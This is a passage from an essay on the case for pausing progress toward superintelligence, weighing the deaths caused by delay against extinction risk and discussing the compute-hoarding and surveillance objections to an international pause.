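Max More had made a similar argument against Joy, citing the people who would die during a halt. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year. Counting only people now living, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance that everyone dies by more than 0.75 percentage points, even if superintelligence would end all these deaths at once. Someone who puts that chance at 10 per cent and thinks a year of safety work would reduce it to 8 per cent should want the delay. They should want to go ahead once further work stopped reducing the risk by much. In Bostrom's own models, the best course is often to move quickly to a very capable system and then pause briefly before using it fully.

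The argument from benefits is strong against a permanent ban but weak against a delay that people use well. It also depends on the cures requiring superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would let people keep existing AI, and much medical work could continue with it. Some cures would still come later, and the patients who died waiting would have had no say in the decision, nor would the people killed by an uncontrolled machine if there were no delay.

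Opponents have two further objections. The first is that companies might keep accumulating chips and ideas during a pause and make a sudden leap when it ended, which could be more dangerous than steady progress. Limiting chip production or ending the pause in stages would reduce that risk. The second is that governments rarely give up emergency powers, and an agency that monitors the world's advanced computers could help a government monopolise AI or watch its citizens. Inspectors can limit what they look at while dangerous work needs a large data centre, but this gets harder as the work requires less computing power. A long pause would therefore need rules about what inspectors may see and who can overrule them, as well as a way to end it.
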